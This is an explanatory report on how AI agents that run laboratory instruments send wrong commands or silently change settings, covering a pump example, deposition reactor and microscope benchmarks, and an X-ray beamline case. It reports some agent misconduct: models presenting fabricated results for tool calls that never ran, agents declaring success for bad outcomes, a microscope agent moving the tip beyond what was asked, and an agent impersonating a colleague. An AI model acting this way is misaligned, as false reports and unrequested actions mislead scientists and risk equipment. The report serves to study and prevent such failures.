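# Reliability of AI agents that operate laboratory and industrial tools: wrong commands, silent parameter changes and human review

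## How an AI agent operates an instrument and where a setting can change on the way

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now run scientific equipment. A scientist types a request in ordinary words, and software built around the model sends commands to a microscope, a coating chamber or an X-ray beamline and returns the results. Coscientist, which planned and ran chemical reactions in 2023, was an early example. Such a system is called an agent, meaning a language model that pursues a task over several steps by choosing actions and reading their results. A setting passes through several pieces of software between the request and the machine, and any of them can change it. Sometimes the change produces no error message, and the experiment that runs differs from the one the scientist asked for.

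### From a request to a moving part

A language model produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into commands for a valve or a motor, runs them and returns the results. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, compared four laboratory systems and found much the same arrangement in each.

The harness first sends the model the user's request and a description of the functions the model may use. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments, often in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The harness parses the call and passes it to a driver, a program that translates it into the device's own command language. After the device acts, the driver returns a result to the harness, which adds it to the model's input for the next round. The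 cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

The model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different calls. The harness and the driver are usually conventional programs that handle the same input the same way every time, so they are the natural place for checks.

Laboratories used to write a new connection for each instrument. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and gave to the Linux Foundation a year later. In the current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The agent's side fetches the list, sends a call and receives content with an error flag. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer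 mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected an MCP server with 17 tools to a sputtering machine, which builds mirrors from layers a few nanometres thick.

An MCP schema can require an argument to be a number, but it has no standard way to require a unit, such as millilitres per minute. The unit appears only in the free-text description, if at all. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives this gap as one reason for designing a separate protocol for instruments.

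### One number through five stages

In an invented example, a chemist wants a pump to feed a reagent at 30 millilitres per hour, which is 0.5 millilitres per minute. The software function that sets the pump's rate takes a value in millilitres per minute, and the driver allows at most 10.

| Stage | Flow rate (mL/min) | What happens (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meant by the scientist | 0.5 | The request reads "30 mL per hour" |
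| 2. Written in the call | 30 | The model copies the 30 and misses the change of unit |
| 3. Accepted by the driver | 10 | The driver clips the value to its maximum |
| 4. In force at the device | 10 | The pump's controller stores 10 |
| 5. Physically reached | 8.7 | Worn tubing delivers less than the controller assumes |

The driver returns "success", because it did set a flow rate. The reagent flows about 17 times too fast.

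A setpoint is the value that a command tells a device to reach or hold, here 10. A readback is a value that the device or a sensor reports after a command. Here, a readback from the controller's memory is 10, and one from a flow meter in the tube is 8.7. Either readback can reveal the mistake only if some part of the system still holds the original request, including its unit.

Real systems can go wrong at each of these points. Unit errors are a common enough concern that *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) uses a second, different model to check that an expression such as "2 hours" has been converted correctly to the instrument's units.

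Some control software clips out-of-range values as standard behaviour. The manual page *Analog Output Record (ao)* describes how this works in EPICS, which runs much of the equipment at particle accelerators and synchrotrons. If an engineer has configured drive limits, the software forces the value inside them. It then restricts how far the value can move in one step, if a rate limit is set, and converts the result to a raw integer if the hardware needs one. It also writes the clipped value back into the field that held the desired output. That field will therefore match the readback when someone later compares them, though neither contains the original request. The readback may come from the hardware or only from the driver, so a match may show only that the driver kept a copy of what it sent.

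This clipping is deliberate. The developer manual for IBEX, another instrument-control package, advises in *PV with a limited range* that an out-of-range setpoint should be set to the largest possible value, so that scripts can do the best they can. The Model Context Protocol instead lists "value out of range" among the errors a tool should report. Clipping is reasonable for an unattended overnight script written by someone who knows the limits. In the pump example, it removes the only signal that would have exposed the unit error. If the driver had refused 30, the model would have rechecked its arithmetic.

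The fourth stage failed repeatedly on the sputtering machine. The first pressure setpoint sent after a run did not engage the controller until it was sent a second time. This fault at least paused the run, and Penkov and colleagues report that the agent's retry cleared it all five times.

A silent parameter change occurs when the value reached, x₅, differs from the intended value, x₁, by more than the experiment's tolerance, τ (|x₅ − x₁| > τ), while the returned status is success. Parameter drift is a silent parameter change in which the difference grows over successive steps. The tolerance has to come from the experiment, since no pump delivers exactly the value its controller holds. An engineer needs the three intermediate values to find the fault, although they are not part of the definition.

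In the real case of the mirrors, the target was a repeating layer pair 6.85 nanometres thick, and the researchers set a tolerance of 3% before depositing anything. The first two mirrors they scored came out at 8.254 and 8.191 nanometres, about 20% too thick, although every step had run and no alarm had gone off. The layer times were correct for the laboratory's recorded deposition rates, but carbon was now depositing 30% faster than recorded. The two mirrors agreed to within 0.8%, so repeating the run would only have made the wrong thickness seem more reliable. An X-ray measurement made outside the control system revealed the error, and the agent's next recipe, corrected using that measurement, came within 2.26% of the target.

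### Errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

A malformed call names a function that does not exist or breaks the required format. A rejected argument has the right form but a value that the tool does not accept. The Model Context Protocol reports these as two different kinds of error and recommends passing the second kind to the model so that it can correct itself. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a case in a self-driving laboratory. An agent requested an acquisition time of 1.64 from a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument, which rejected the value and listed the ones it allowed: 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4. The agent concluded that the run had produced no valid measurement, stopped the campaign and had the script patched. The run was lost, but no false values entered the data.

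Other errors produce no message, and some come with a report of success. These are silent failures.

- A wrong but valid argument. The pump's 30 is one. On the sputtering machine, the configuration file had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped, so every early recipe that the agent tried on the emulator was correct by the description and wrong for the machine. The safety layer had no means of noticing. An author found the swap while preparing new instructions, before any run in the real chamber.
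- An ignored argument. The same machine's recipe language accepts full parameter names such as "DutyCycle" and ignores abbreviated ones without an error, leaving the old setting in force.
- An unrequested action. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", wrote to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.
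- A command without physical effect. One form of the sputtering machine's manual device command passed as accepted, left no trace in any log and went nowhere. The caller believed that a power supply was on while it stayed off.
- A false report of completion. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, run an agent for data analysis at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. The gateway between their software and the models could drop a tool call without reporting it. Asked to compare two calibrations, models then returned a geometry table, file sizes and a verdict that the checksums matched, for commands that had never run.

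On the sputtering machine, every tool that changes something reports success as soon as the control program accepts the request. Refusals by the safety interlocks and later alarms appear only in an event log. Penkov and colleagues therefore prescribe a second call after each command to read the device's state. This helps only if the reading is current. In their first chamber run, the power-supply readback was stale while the supplies delivered 0 volts, so the agent could not tell that there was no plasma. A person at the machine noticed and ordered the abort.

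To guard against false reports, Tripathi and colleagues use a harness that blocks any answer containing a tool call if no tool ran in that turn. The harness forces a retry and, after repeated failures, returns a plain statement that nothing executed. They point out that this check establishes whether a tool ran, but not whether it did anything useful. For example, a curve fit can report success while returning roughly its starting value.

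Agents handle mistakes better when they get an error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival environment, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but dropped details and final steps when no error prompted them. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found no significant correlation between how often a model's calls raised errors and its overall success rate, and suggests that error messages may help models adjust.

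Giving the agent more information would not be enough by itself, though. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent software systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample included only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents catch their own mistakes. Still, a readback that contradicts the setpoint is this sort of evidence, and comparing the two has to be a required step.

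### Hard limits and approval steps

A hard limit is a bound on commands, enforced by ordinary software or hardware, that the model cannot override. The alternative is to write the rule into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Tripathi and colleagues compared the two on a simulated motor controller, using four models and 50 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe moves. When the rules were only in the instructions, 15 of 200 trials produced a dangerous command, mostly a very large single move or a target out of range. No trial did when the rules were in code. The 15 is more informative than the zero, which is close to guaranteed because the code blocks the kinds of command the test looks for.

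Hard limits protect equipment but do much less to keep an experiment correct. If the chemist's 0.5 had become 5 instead of 30, the pump would have accepted the wrong value unchanged because it was below the limit of 10.

At an approval step, the system waits for a person to accept a proposed action. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but does not require it. In the pump example, the screen would show the person a flow rate of 30, the number the chemist typed, because they approve the call at stage two and the driver changes the value at stage three. Zhu and colleagues propose cryptographically tying each approval of a hazardous operation to the exact task and its parameters, and also checking the instrument's physical limits before anything runs. The design has not yet been tested.

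### How small error rates add up

Suppose each call goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. One call is right with probability 1 − p, and all n calls are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each call independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 calls is about 63%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is still about 10%. Keeping it under 5% requires an error rate of roughly 1 in 2,000 calls.

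The chance of at least one error depends on the assumption that calls fail independently. If all hundred calls share one possible cause of failure, such as a wrong unit in a configuration file, that chance is only 1%, but any error affects all hundred. If no two calls can fail in the same run, the chance can be as high as 100%. In every case the expected number of bad calls is one, but the errors may be scattered across runs or occur all together, as with the swapped valve labels.

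The value of p can also change during a task. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates a model's accuracy when every earlier step is correct from its accuracy when its own mistakes carry forward, because an early mistake can corrupt everything that depends on it. Other evidence suggests the opposite effect. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, drops an earlier hypothesis of a constant failure rate and concludes that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. The longest chains succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the product of the single-task success rates would predict.

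That last result is less reassuring for laboratories than it looks. The grader checks only the end of a chain and the earlier steps it depends on, so a model can pass without getting all twenty steps right. Every obstacle in the benchmark can also be discovered from the documentation or a truthful error message. Real agents beat the formula partly by recovering from errors, but they can't recover from an error they never detect. For silent failures, the simple formula is probably the better starting point, though one shared cause can spoil a whole campaign.

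### Why physical work differs

Most of this also applies to agents that book flights or edit code, but operating an instrument can have effects that a restart cannot undo. Zhu and colleagues note that instrument operations consume reagents and sometimes irreplaceable samples, take minutes or hours, and can injure people or destroy equipment. Tripathi and colleagues grade their test tasks by what a mistake would lead to at a working beamline: no loss, lost computing time, lost beam time or a repair.

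Retrying and aborting work differently on an instrument than in ordinary software. A program that loses its connection can often send the request again, but a repeated instrument command may toggle a valve twice, so the sputtering machine's bridge retries only read commands. An abort on that machine starts a shutdown that takes about 30 seconds, and the abort call returns long before the machine is safe.

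Bad data can also affect later steps. Yanguas-Gil gives the example of chip manufacturing, where contamination or a low yield can pass through several processing steps before anyone detects it. The risk is greatest in a closed loop, where each result determines the next experiment or adjustment. In a self-driving laboratory, for example, software uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, and automated equipment carries it out. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that such automation could also "automate error". In the pump example, the software would record the yield measured at 8.7 millilitres per minute as the yield at 0.5, and use that incorrect record to choose the next flow rate.

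## Deposition reactor and atomic force microscope: how often agents send the wrong command

The pump error was an invented example, but two groups have counted real ones. One, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, works on a reactor that grows thin films. The other, led from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, works on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. The models they tested are now at least a generation old, so the scores don't describe current models.

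### A reactor that works in cycles

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) grows a film in repeated cycles, each of which adds about a tenth of a nanometre or less. Four durations, t₁ to t₄, define a cycle. During t₁, the reactor lets in a precursor, a gas whose molecules stick to the surface until no free sites remain. During t₂, it purges the leftover gas. During t₃, it lets in a second gas, the coreactant, which reacts with the attached layer and leaves the surface ready for more precursor. During t₄, it purges again. The usual precursor and coreactant for alumina (aluminium oxide) are trimethylaluminium (TMA) and water.

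Because each reaction stops when the surface is full, the number of cycles sets the thickness of the film, provided both doses are long enough. A short dose leaves sites empty and makes the film too thin. A short purge lets the two gases meet in the chamber, where they can deposit material continuously. The valves open for whatever time the software sets, so neither mistake necessarily raises an error.

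Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process*, models the effect of the doses, assuming perfect purges. A precursor dose leaves a fraction a = e^(−k₁t₁) of the free sites empty, and a coreactant dose leaves a fraction b = e^(−k₃t₃) of the attached precursor unreacted, where k₁ and k₃ are the speeds of the two reactions. After several cycles the surface settles into a repeating pattern, and the growth per cycle is

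G = G₀ (1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − ab),

where G₀ is the growth when both doses are long enough. Take k₁ = 1 per second, k₃ = 4 per second and a coreactant dose of 1.5 seconds. A precursor dose of 1 second then gives 63% of full growth, 2 seconds gives 86%, 4 seconds 98% and 8 seconds more than 99%. Whoever runs the reactor has to find the point where a longer dose stops being worth the time and the gas.

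### One request and its valid wrong answers

*Design and performance of AI agents interfacing with an atomic layer deposition tool* (Yanguas-Gil, Jones, Kim and two colleagues, 2026) describes the real reactor and a test of single calls. The model receives the request and a description of the reactor's current configuration. Its JSON call gives the channel numbers of the two gases and the number of cycles. A small set of Python functions translates the call and sends it over a network to LabVIEW, the control program that operates the valves.

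Some requests named the chemicals, as in "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water". Another 30 named only the material, as in "Grow ten cycles of alumina", and the model had to work out which of the connected gases would make it. Each model attempted these 30 requests five times. The test scored each call against the correct one, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for a perfect match. Yanguas-Gil reproduces the results in the later review.

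| Model | Chemicals named | Only the material named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Most of the models could turn a named recipe into a call without a mistake, but choosing the recipe was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below the older Claude Sonnet 4 in both columns.

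To illustrate a wrong answer with an invented configuration, suppose the reactor has TMA on channel 1, water on channel 2, diethylzinc on channel 3 and ozone on channel 4. The user asks for ten cycles of alumina.

| Precursor, coreactant, cycles | Valid call? | What the reactor would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | Yes | Grow about 1 nm of alumina, as requested |
| 3, 2, 10 | Yes | Grow zinc oxide |
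| 1, 2, 100 | Yes | Grow alumina ten times too thick |
| 1, 4, 10 | Yes | Grow alumina with ozone, which may or may not suit the user |
| 1, 1, 10 | Yes, unless a rule forbids it | Add almost nothing after the first dose |
| 7, 2, 10 | No | Nothing, because channel 7 does not exist |

A rule that the two channels must differ would stop the fifth call. An upper bound might stop a request for 100,000 cycles, but not one for 100, which is an ordinary number. No check on format or range can stop the zinc oxide command, because another user may want zinc oxide. Stopping it would require comparing the command with this user's request for alumina and with the gases that make alumina.

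The real errors split in the same way. Some replies were not usable JSON, which any parser detects. Others named the wrong channels, or gave the right process with a wrong number. Models did worse on processes with little published literature and on those with counterintuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidant to grow a pure metal. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues also found that responses to the hardest requests varied considerably. Repeating a request several times before the reactor starts would therefore expose some wrong choices, but not those the model makes consistently.

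### Letting the agent choose the dose times

In the closed-loop study, Yanguas-Gil had an agent decide what the reactor should do next, which the single-call test had not required. The agent had to find the two dose times by itself, with the purge times already fixed. It requested trial growths, received the growth per cycle for each, and either requested more or declared the process optimised. The reactor was a simulation built on the formula above, so the right answer was known in advance. The agent used the model twice in each round, first to write out its reasoning as free text and then to convert that text into JSON with the next doses to try and two flags, one for "optimized" and one for a process that is not self-limiting.

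OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 each worked on five simulated processes from two starting guesses, with ten runs per condition. The agent reported success in 199 of the 200 runs.

The doses GPT-5 chose varied widely. In one process, where both reactions were slow, its final precursor dose averaged 2.5 seconds (standard deviation 0.9 seconds) when it started from doses of 0.2 seconds, and 5.5 seconds when it started from 2 seconds. All twenty runs were reported as successful, but those that started from 0.2 seconds reached on average only 86% of the full growth per cycle, which would make a film about 14% too thin.

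Dose times can vary between runs and still produce good films. Once the surface is nearly full, extra seconds hardly change the growth. The runs that started from 2 seconds averaged 99% of the full value, even though their doses also differed by nearly a second. Over all conditions, the median shortfall was 2%, and three quarters of the runs came within about 5% of the full value. The agent typically needed 10 to 15 experiments, roughly as many as a human expert, and its instructions contained little help. Yanguas-Gil describes the set-up as a worst case. But the agent reported success for both good and bad settings, so a user could not have used the report to tell which were good.

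In 3 of 10 runs in one condition and 4 of 10 in another, the agent recommended doses it had never tried. A harness could catch much of this by running the proposed doses, then running them again at twice the length before accepting the result. In the worked example above, doubling a 2-second precursor dose raises growth from 86% to 98%, which would show that 2 seconds was too short.

In one run of a follow-up test, the model made an error when converting its free-text reasoning to JSON. It misread the text as concluding that the process was not self-limiting and set the flag that ends the search, and the harness acted on it. This corresponds to stage two in the pump example, except that the model misinterpreted its own analysis instead of a person's request.

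The agent had most difficulty when the process was not self-limiting. Yanguas-Gil added a steady background growth of 0.3, 0.48 or 0.6 nanometres per minute, as if some coreactant had stayed in the chamber. The agent recognised the problem in only 3, 6 and 5 out of ten runs, respectively. Even at the highest rate, a 1-second dose adds just 0.01 nanometres, a tenth of a normal cycle, which is easy to mistake for the last part of the approach to saturation. In one run where the agent found the problem, it had tried doses of up to 15 seconds, and growth had climbed from 0.103 to 0.246 nanometres per cycle with no plateau. In the runs where it missed the problem, it had generally stopped at shorter doses. Its written reasoning was mostly sound for the data it had, but it had not collected the data that would have changed its conclusion.

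When the harness gave o3 all its earlier reasoning along with the measurements, the final doses varied about as much as before.

Results also varied between runs in another simulated reactor. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) gave agents fictitious chemicals and asked them to work out the rules of the chemistry. In one set-up, an agent had to heat a chemical to 550 kelvin and apply it for at least 40 seconds to see the full reaction. No run found this in an hour of simulated time, and doubling the time did not help. The researchers then added a hint about how much a single layer should weigh. Of the next three runs, one still missed the reaction, one mistook growth from a decomposing gas for atomic layer deposition, and one got it right. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the Argonne result that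 an agent's conclusions depend heavily on which experiments it happens to choose.

### A microscope that runs the agent's code

An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. A feedback loop raises and lowers the tip to keep the force on the surface steady, and a wrong movement can damage the equipment. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected language models to such a microscope through a system called AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant).

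In AILA, a planner built on a language model passes each request to one of two agents. The AFM Handler Agent operates the microscope by looking up the instrument's documentation, writing a Python script and running it. The Data Handler Agent analyses the images and tunes the feedback loop. An agent writes "NEED HELP" to hand the task over and "FINAL ANSWER" to end it.

The Argonne reactor accepts a short form with a few fields, whereas a script for the microscope can combine any commands that its Python interface accepts, so the script can be wrong in many more ways. If a script raises an error, AILA returns the message to the agent for another attempt, up to 20 times. If the script runs without an error, AILA treats the result as final and does not check whether the script did what the user asked for.

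The team wrote a test set of 100 tasks, AFMBench, and ran it on the real microscope. A basic task might be to change one scan parameter, while an advanced one might be to capture an image and calculate the surface roughness. Sixty-nine tasks need more than one tool, and 17 need both agents. Each model attempted every task three times, and researchers checked the logs and the microscope's software by hand.

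GPT-4o failed in 29% of its 300 trials. Code generation errors accounted for 21.7 percentage points, failure to follow instructions for 5.7, choosing the wrong agent for 1.3 and choosing the wrong tool for 0.3. The January 2025 preprint by Mandal, Soni and colleagues, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, gave 15 points for failure to follow instructions, but that would bring the total to 38.3%, so this report uses the journal's 5.7.

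GPT-3.5 failed in 66.7% of trials (66.6% in the journal version), Llama 3.3 in about 61% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 52%. More than half of Claude's failures came from giving a task to the wrong agent. Claude had outscored the other models in earlier written tests on materials science, so knowing the subject did not guarantee that a model could run the instrument.

Code-generation failures, the largest category, are probably the least worrying because the user knows that the task failed. AILA recorded one when 20 attempts had not produced a working script. Instruction errors, which occurred in 5.7% of trials (about 17 of 300), include scripts that ran correctly but did more than the user had asked. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking". In their main example, GPT-4o was only supposed to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in ways the researchers considered risky.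 In another case, it was asked to capture an image and calculate the friction, but it carried out further actions as well.

The researchers suggest that the models may act from memory instead of following the instructions. This is plausible because many example scripts presumably move the tip towards the surface after a new cantilever is installed, and a model could write that usual next step. But the experiments do not test this explanation.

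AILA's safeguards would not have prevented the tip movement. The team withheld documentation from the agent for operations that could ruin the instrument, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and left those to trained people. Tip control counts as an ordinary operation because experiments need it. Withholding documentation is also weaker than a hard limit, since a model may still know a command from its training. To catch sleepwalking, a check would have to compare the script's operations with the request before the script runs, so that a script for changing the cantilever could not move the tip. The team considered human review of risky actions but left it out because waiting for people would slow the instrument.

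The system could also complete whole experiments. With GPT-4o, it measured friction on graphite at six settings of the feedback loop, wrote its own scripts and plotted the results without further help. However, GPT-4o sometimes did only part of the experiment, depending on how the same request was worded.

### What newer models changed

Instrument tests of 2026 models use different tasks from AFMBench, so their scores can't be compared with AFMBench scores to measure progress. The newer tests do suggest that the problem has shifted from writing a usable command towards checking what the command did.

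The sputtering machine is the best example on real hardware. Claude Opus 5 wrote the recipes for the emulator and the first chamber run, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the later ones. Each recipe was a complete program in the machine's own language, which is harder to write than the names of two gases and a number of cycles. Penkov and colleagues report that the thickness error fell from 20% in the first scored mirrors to 0.79% after a second round of measurements. The researchers amended the agent's instructions seven times, and three of the amendments supplied knowledge about the process that the laboratory's calibration record lacked. They never deposited the human-written recipe they had planned as a comparison. The campaign shows that a current model can do this work with support, but four scored mirrors are too few to show how often it would fail.

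Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Words to World*, tested GPT-6 Astra, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on 11 kinds of device task. In one, the agent pipettes, dilutes and measures in a simulated biology laboratory, where an early mistake can spoil later steps. Average scores on this task ranged from 59% to 85% and depended heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 74% with OpenAI's Codex and 59% with a harness called Pi. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored highest, using a third harness. Each combination had only 10 to 30 cases, so small differences mean little, but a laboratory cannot assume that a model will score the same in a different harness.

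The newer models also overlooked physical changes. In a simulated LEGO building task, Claude Opus 5 declared its recovery successful although the supporting bricks had moved by 66 to 73 millimetres, and it kept planning to place the next piece at the old location. In another case, GPT-6 treated a drift of about 21 millimetres as minor settling and reused its earlier coordinates. Dai and colleagues found a related problem in a simulated home, where agents often scheduled an action but the device was not in the required state at the scheduled time. In its best harness, Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 such tasks.

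### From single calls to a long experiment

GPT-5's perfect score on requests that name the chemicals is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model makes no mistake in n independent calls. Its true error rate, p, could still be high enough that a clean record would occur one time in twenty, which means

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n.

If 30 requests are each repeated five times and none of the 150 calls contains an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2%. By the compounding formula, a 2% error rate would give an 87% chance of at least one error in a 100-call experiment. The real limit is higher because repeating a request adds less evidence than making a new one. Reducing the risk of any error in such an experiment to 5% requires an error rate of 1 in 2,000, and showing that the rate is below that would take about 6,000 calls without a mistake.

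A score below 1 is harder to convert to an error rate because it measures how closely a call matches the right one. GPT-5's 0.93 on requests that name only the material does not mean that 7% of its calls were wrong. The errors also cluster on particular materials, so a laboratory working on an unusual metal may get the wrong gas repeatedly, while one that grows alumina all year may never see an error.

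Tests of single calls leave out some of the decisions in a long experiment. In the closed-loop study, the agent could send the simulated reactor only valid dose times and still end up with a film 14% too thin because it stopped looking too early. Scoring the calls an agent sends also misses any call it omits. R&D World reports such omissions in AutoLabs, a system that plans chemistry experiments for laboratory robots. An expert who worked with AutoLabs improved the results considerably but missed some errors, including absent stir-rate commands and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. The developers of AutoLabs had already split the original single agent into several because it tended to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grew longer. An instrument's physical state can also change between calls without any readback showing it, as happens with the tip of a scanning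 tunnelling microscope.

Yanguas-Gil therefore recommends testing agents first on single calls, which researchers can score without connecting an instrument, and then on full closed-loop runs with a simulated instrument, repeated often enough to show how much the results vary. However, a simulated reactor deposits material at whatever rate its programmer chose, so it would not have revealed the outdated carbon rate used for the first sputtered mirrors.

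## X-ray beamline: a step size that was configured but not used

On real hardware, people can find an error of this kind only if they compare the measurements with what the experiment called for. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a scientist made this comparison by eye, after an agent had checked the setting and found nothing wrong. The case occurred at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York State, where electrons circling in a large ring give off intense X-rays. A beamline is a station on the ring where scientists direct those X-rays at a sample.

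One scientist directed a team of agents called VISION-CC through three sessions held weeks apart, totaling more than 50 active hours. The main sample was a film of rod-shaped nanoparticles. The X-ray scattering pattern has sixfold symmetry where the rods stand upright and twofold symmetry where they lie flat. The scientist wanted a map of where each arrangement occurs and how its direction changes across the film.

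### How the team chose where to measure

A conventional map follows a fixed grid. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual command for such a map at another beamline. The command names two motors, gives each a start, an end and a number of steps, and sets the exposure time. The start, end and number of steps determine the step size, so anyone can check the measured positions against the command. VISION-CC instead ran a closed loop, so no command listed the positions in advance.

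A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and shared out the work among four specialist agents, for operating the beamline, analysing images, choosing positions and writing reports. They ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, inside Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code. The agents wrote and revised three ordinary programs, which carried out the loop by leaving text files for one another:

1. The choosing program writes the next position to a request file.
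2. The operating program moves the sample, takes an X-ray image and adds the position to a measurement log.
3. The analysis program extracts a few numbers from the image and adds them to a second log.
4. The choosing program reads the new numbers, updates its model of the film and writes the next request.

For the model, the choosing program relied on gpCAM, a software package that estimates a quantity at places nobody has measured yet. At each position x it gives a prediction m(x) and an uncertainty s(x). One rule the team used picks the position with the highest value of

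m(x) + βs(x),

where β sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose one spot has a predicted brightness of 100 with an uncertainty of 5, and another has 80 with an uncertainty of 15. With β = 1 the first spot wins, 105 to 95. With β = 3 the second wins, 125 to 115, because the program now gives more weight to places it knows little about.

Scientists can now use this method without writing the code. gpCAM's *AI Agent Integration* provides guides that Claude Code uses to turn a plain description of an experiment into a working script, and it is meant for people without deep knowledge of the mathematics or the package. Luthra and colleagues estimate that setting up the loop took one scientist about two hours per session, whereas a basic version used to take three experts about six. The agents changed roughly 27,000 lines of the loop's code over the three sessions. The scientist could hardly have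 read all of that during beam time, so checking the code meant relying on the agents or looking at the code's output.

### Requested at 0.01 mm, measured at 0.05 mm

One of the settings was a minimum step, the smallest spacing allowed between the points the program chose to measure. The team used it to avoid measuring almost the same spot twice. In the third session the configured value was 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent checked and confirmed it.

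The loop kept running without any error message, but the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, five times coarser than the setting allowed. The scientist noticed the pattern in a plot made by the report-writing agent. The agent that chose the positions then found and fixed the fault in the code.

This error probably did little harm. The X-ray beam was 0.1 to 0.2 mm wide, so neighbouring points on the coarse grid already overlapped, and finer spacing would have added only modest detail. The same fault could have done more harm with another parameter, such as the search region, which the scientist also changed during the sessions. If a new region had not taken effect, the beam would have stayed on the wrong part of the film. Beam time is scarce and X-rays can alter a sample, so there may be no second chance to measure it.

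Luthra and colleagues timed 23 changes of this general kind. The changed loop made its first measurement a median of 22 minutes after the scientist's request. That is fast, but it doesn't show that the changes worked, because a program whose new setting has no effect also makes a first measurement.

### Why confirming the setting was not enough

A stored setting affects an experiment only if the program reads it and uses it in the relevant calculation. In a hypothetical version of the fault, the configuration file sets a minimum step of 0.01, but the function that lists the possible positions has 0.05 hard-coded. Anyone who opens the file will see 0.01. The same mismatch would occur if the program read the file only at startup and someone edited the file later.

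The lead agent's confirmation was therefore true, but it covered only the configured step size, not whether that step size was used. An approval step would have had the same weakness, since the scientist would have approved 0.01. The team was already careful about permission, and the agent operating the beamline asked before making even slight changes to a sample's name.

Programmers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland ran into a similar fault in ordinary beamline software operated by a person. PSI (2026) records in its change log for 31 July that interrupting a rotation stopped the motor partway but left the target angle in memory. The software then compared the angle needed for the next scan with the stored target and, because they matched, skipped the rotation. On one instrument this left an air bearing unclamped, and the beamline could not scan until someone changed the setpoint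 slightly by hand.

On two of its instruments, PSI now compares the requested angle with the motor's readback, within a tolerance. On the third, the software also queries the controller to confirm that the whole rotation sequence has finished. While making this repair, the programmers found that the existing status check could only return yes, because it tested whether the controller had returned any text, and "0" passed as well as "1". A check needs its own test, in which someone deliberately creates the fault and sees whether the check reports it.

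Reading back the stage's position after each movement would probably not have revealed the fault at the New York beamline, so a different comparison was needed. Because the agent that corrected the fault was responsible for the program that chose the positions, the positions in the request file were probably already on the coarse grid, and the stage moved to them correctly.

| Automatic check | What it would have found | Outcome |
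|---|---|---|
| Read the stored minimum step | 0.01 mm | Pass |
| Compare requested positions with logged positions | A match, probably | Pass |
| Look for points less than 0.01 mm apart | None | Pass |
| Look for points off the 0.05 mm grid | None | Fail |

The third row shows how easily someone could write the wrong check. Taken literally, a minimum step is a lower bound, so points 0.05 mm apart satisfy a minimum of 0.01 mm. A useful check has to test whether the finer spacing ever appears.

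A short script could do this without knowing the number 0.05 in advance. It would take the coordinates in the measurement log and find the largest spacing that fits them all. For positions of 1.25, 1.40, 1.55 and 2.10 mm, that spacing is 0.05 mm. If the program were really free to move in steps of 0.01 mm, a coordinate would fall on a given 0.05 mm grid about one time in five, and both coordinates of a point one time in 25. Once one point has fixed where the grid lies, the chance that the next n points all land on it is

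(1/25)ⁿ,

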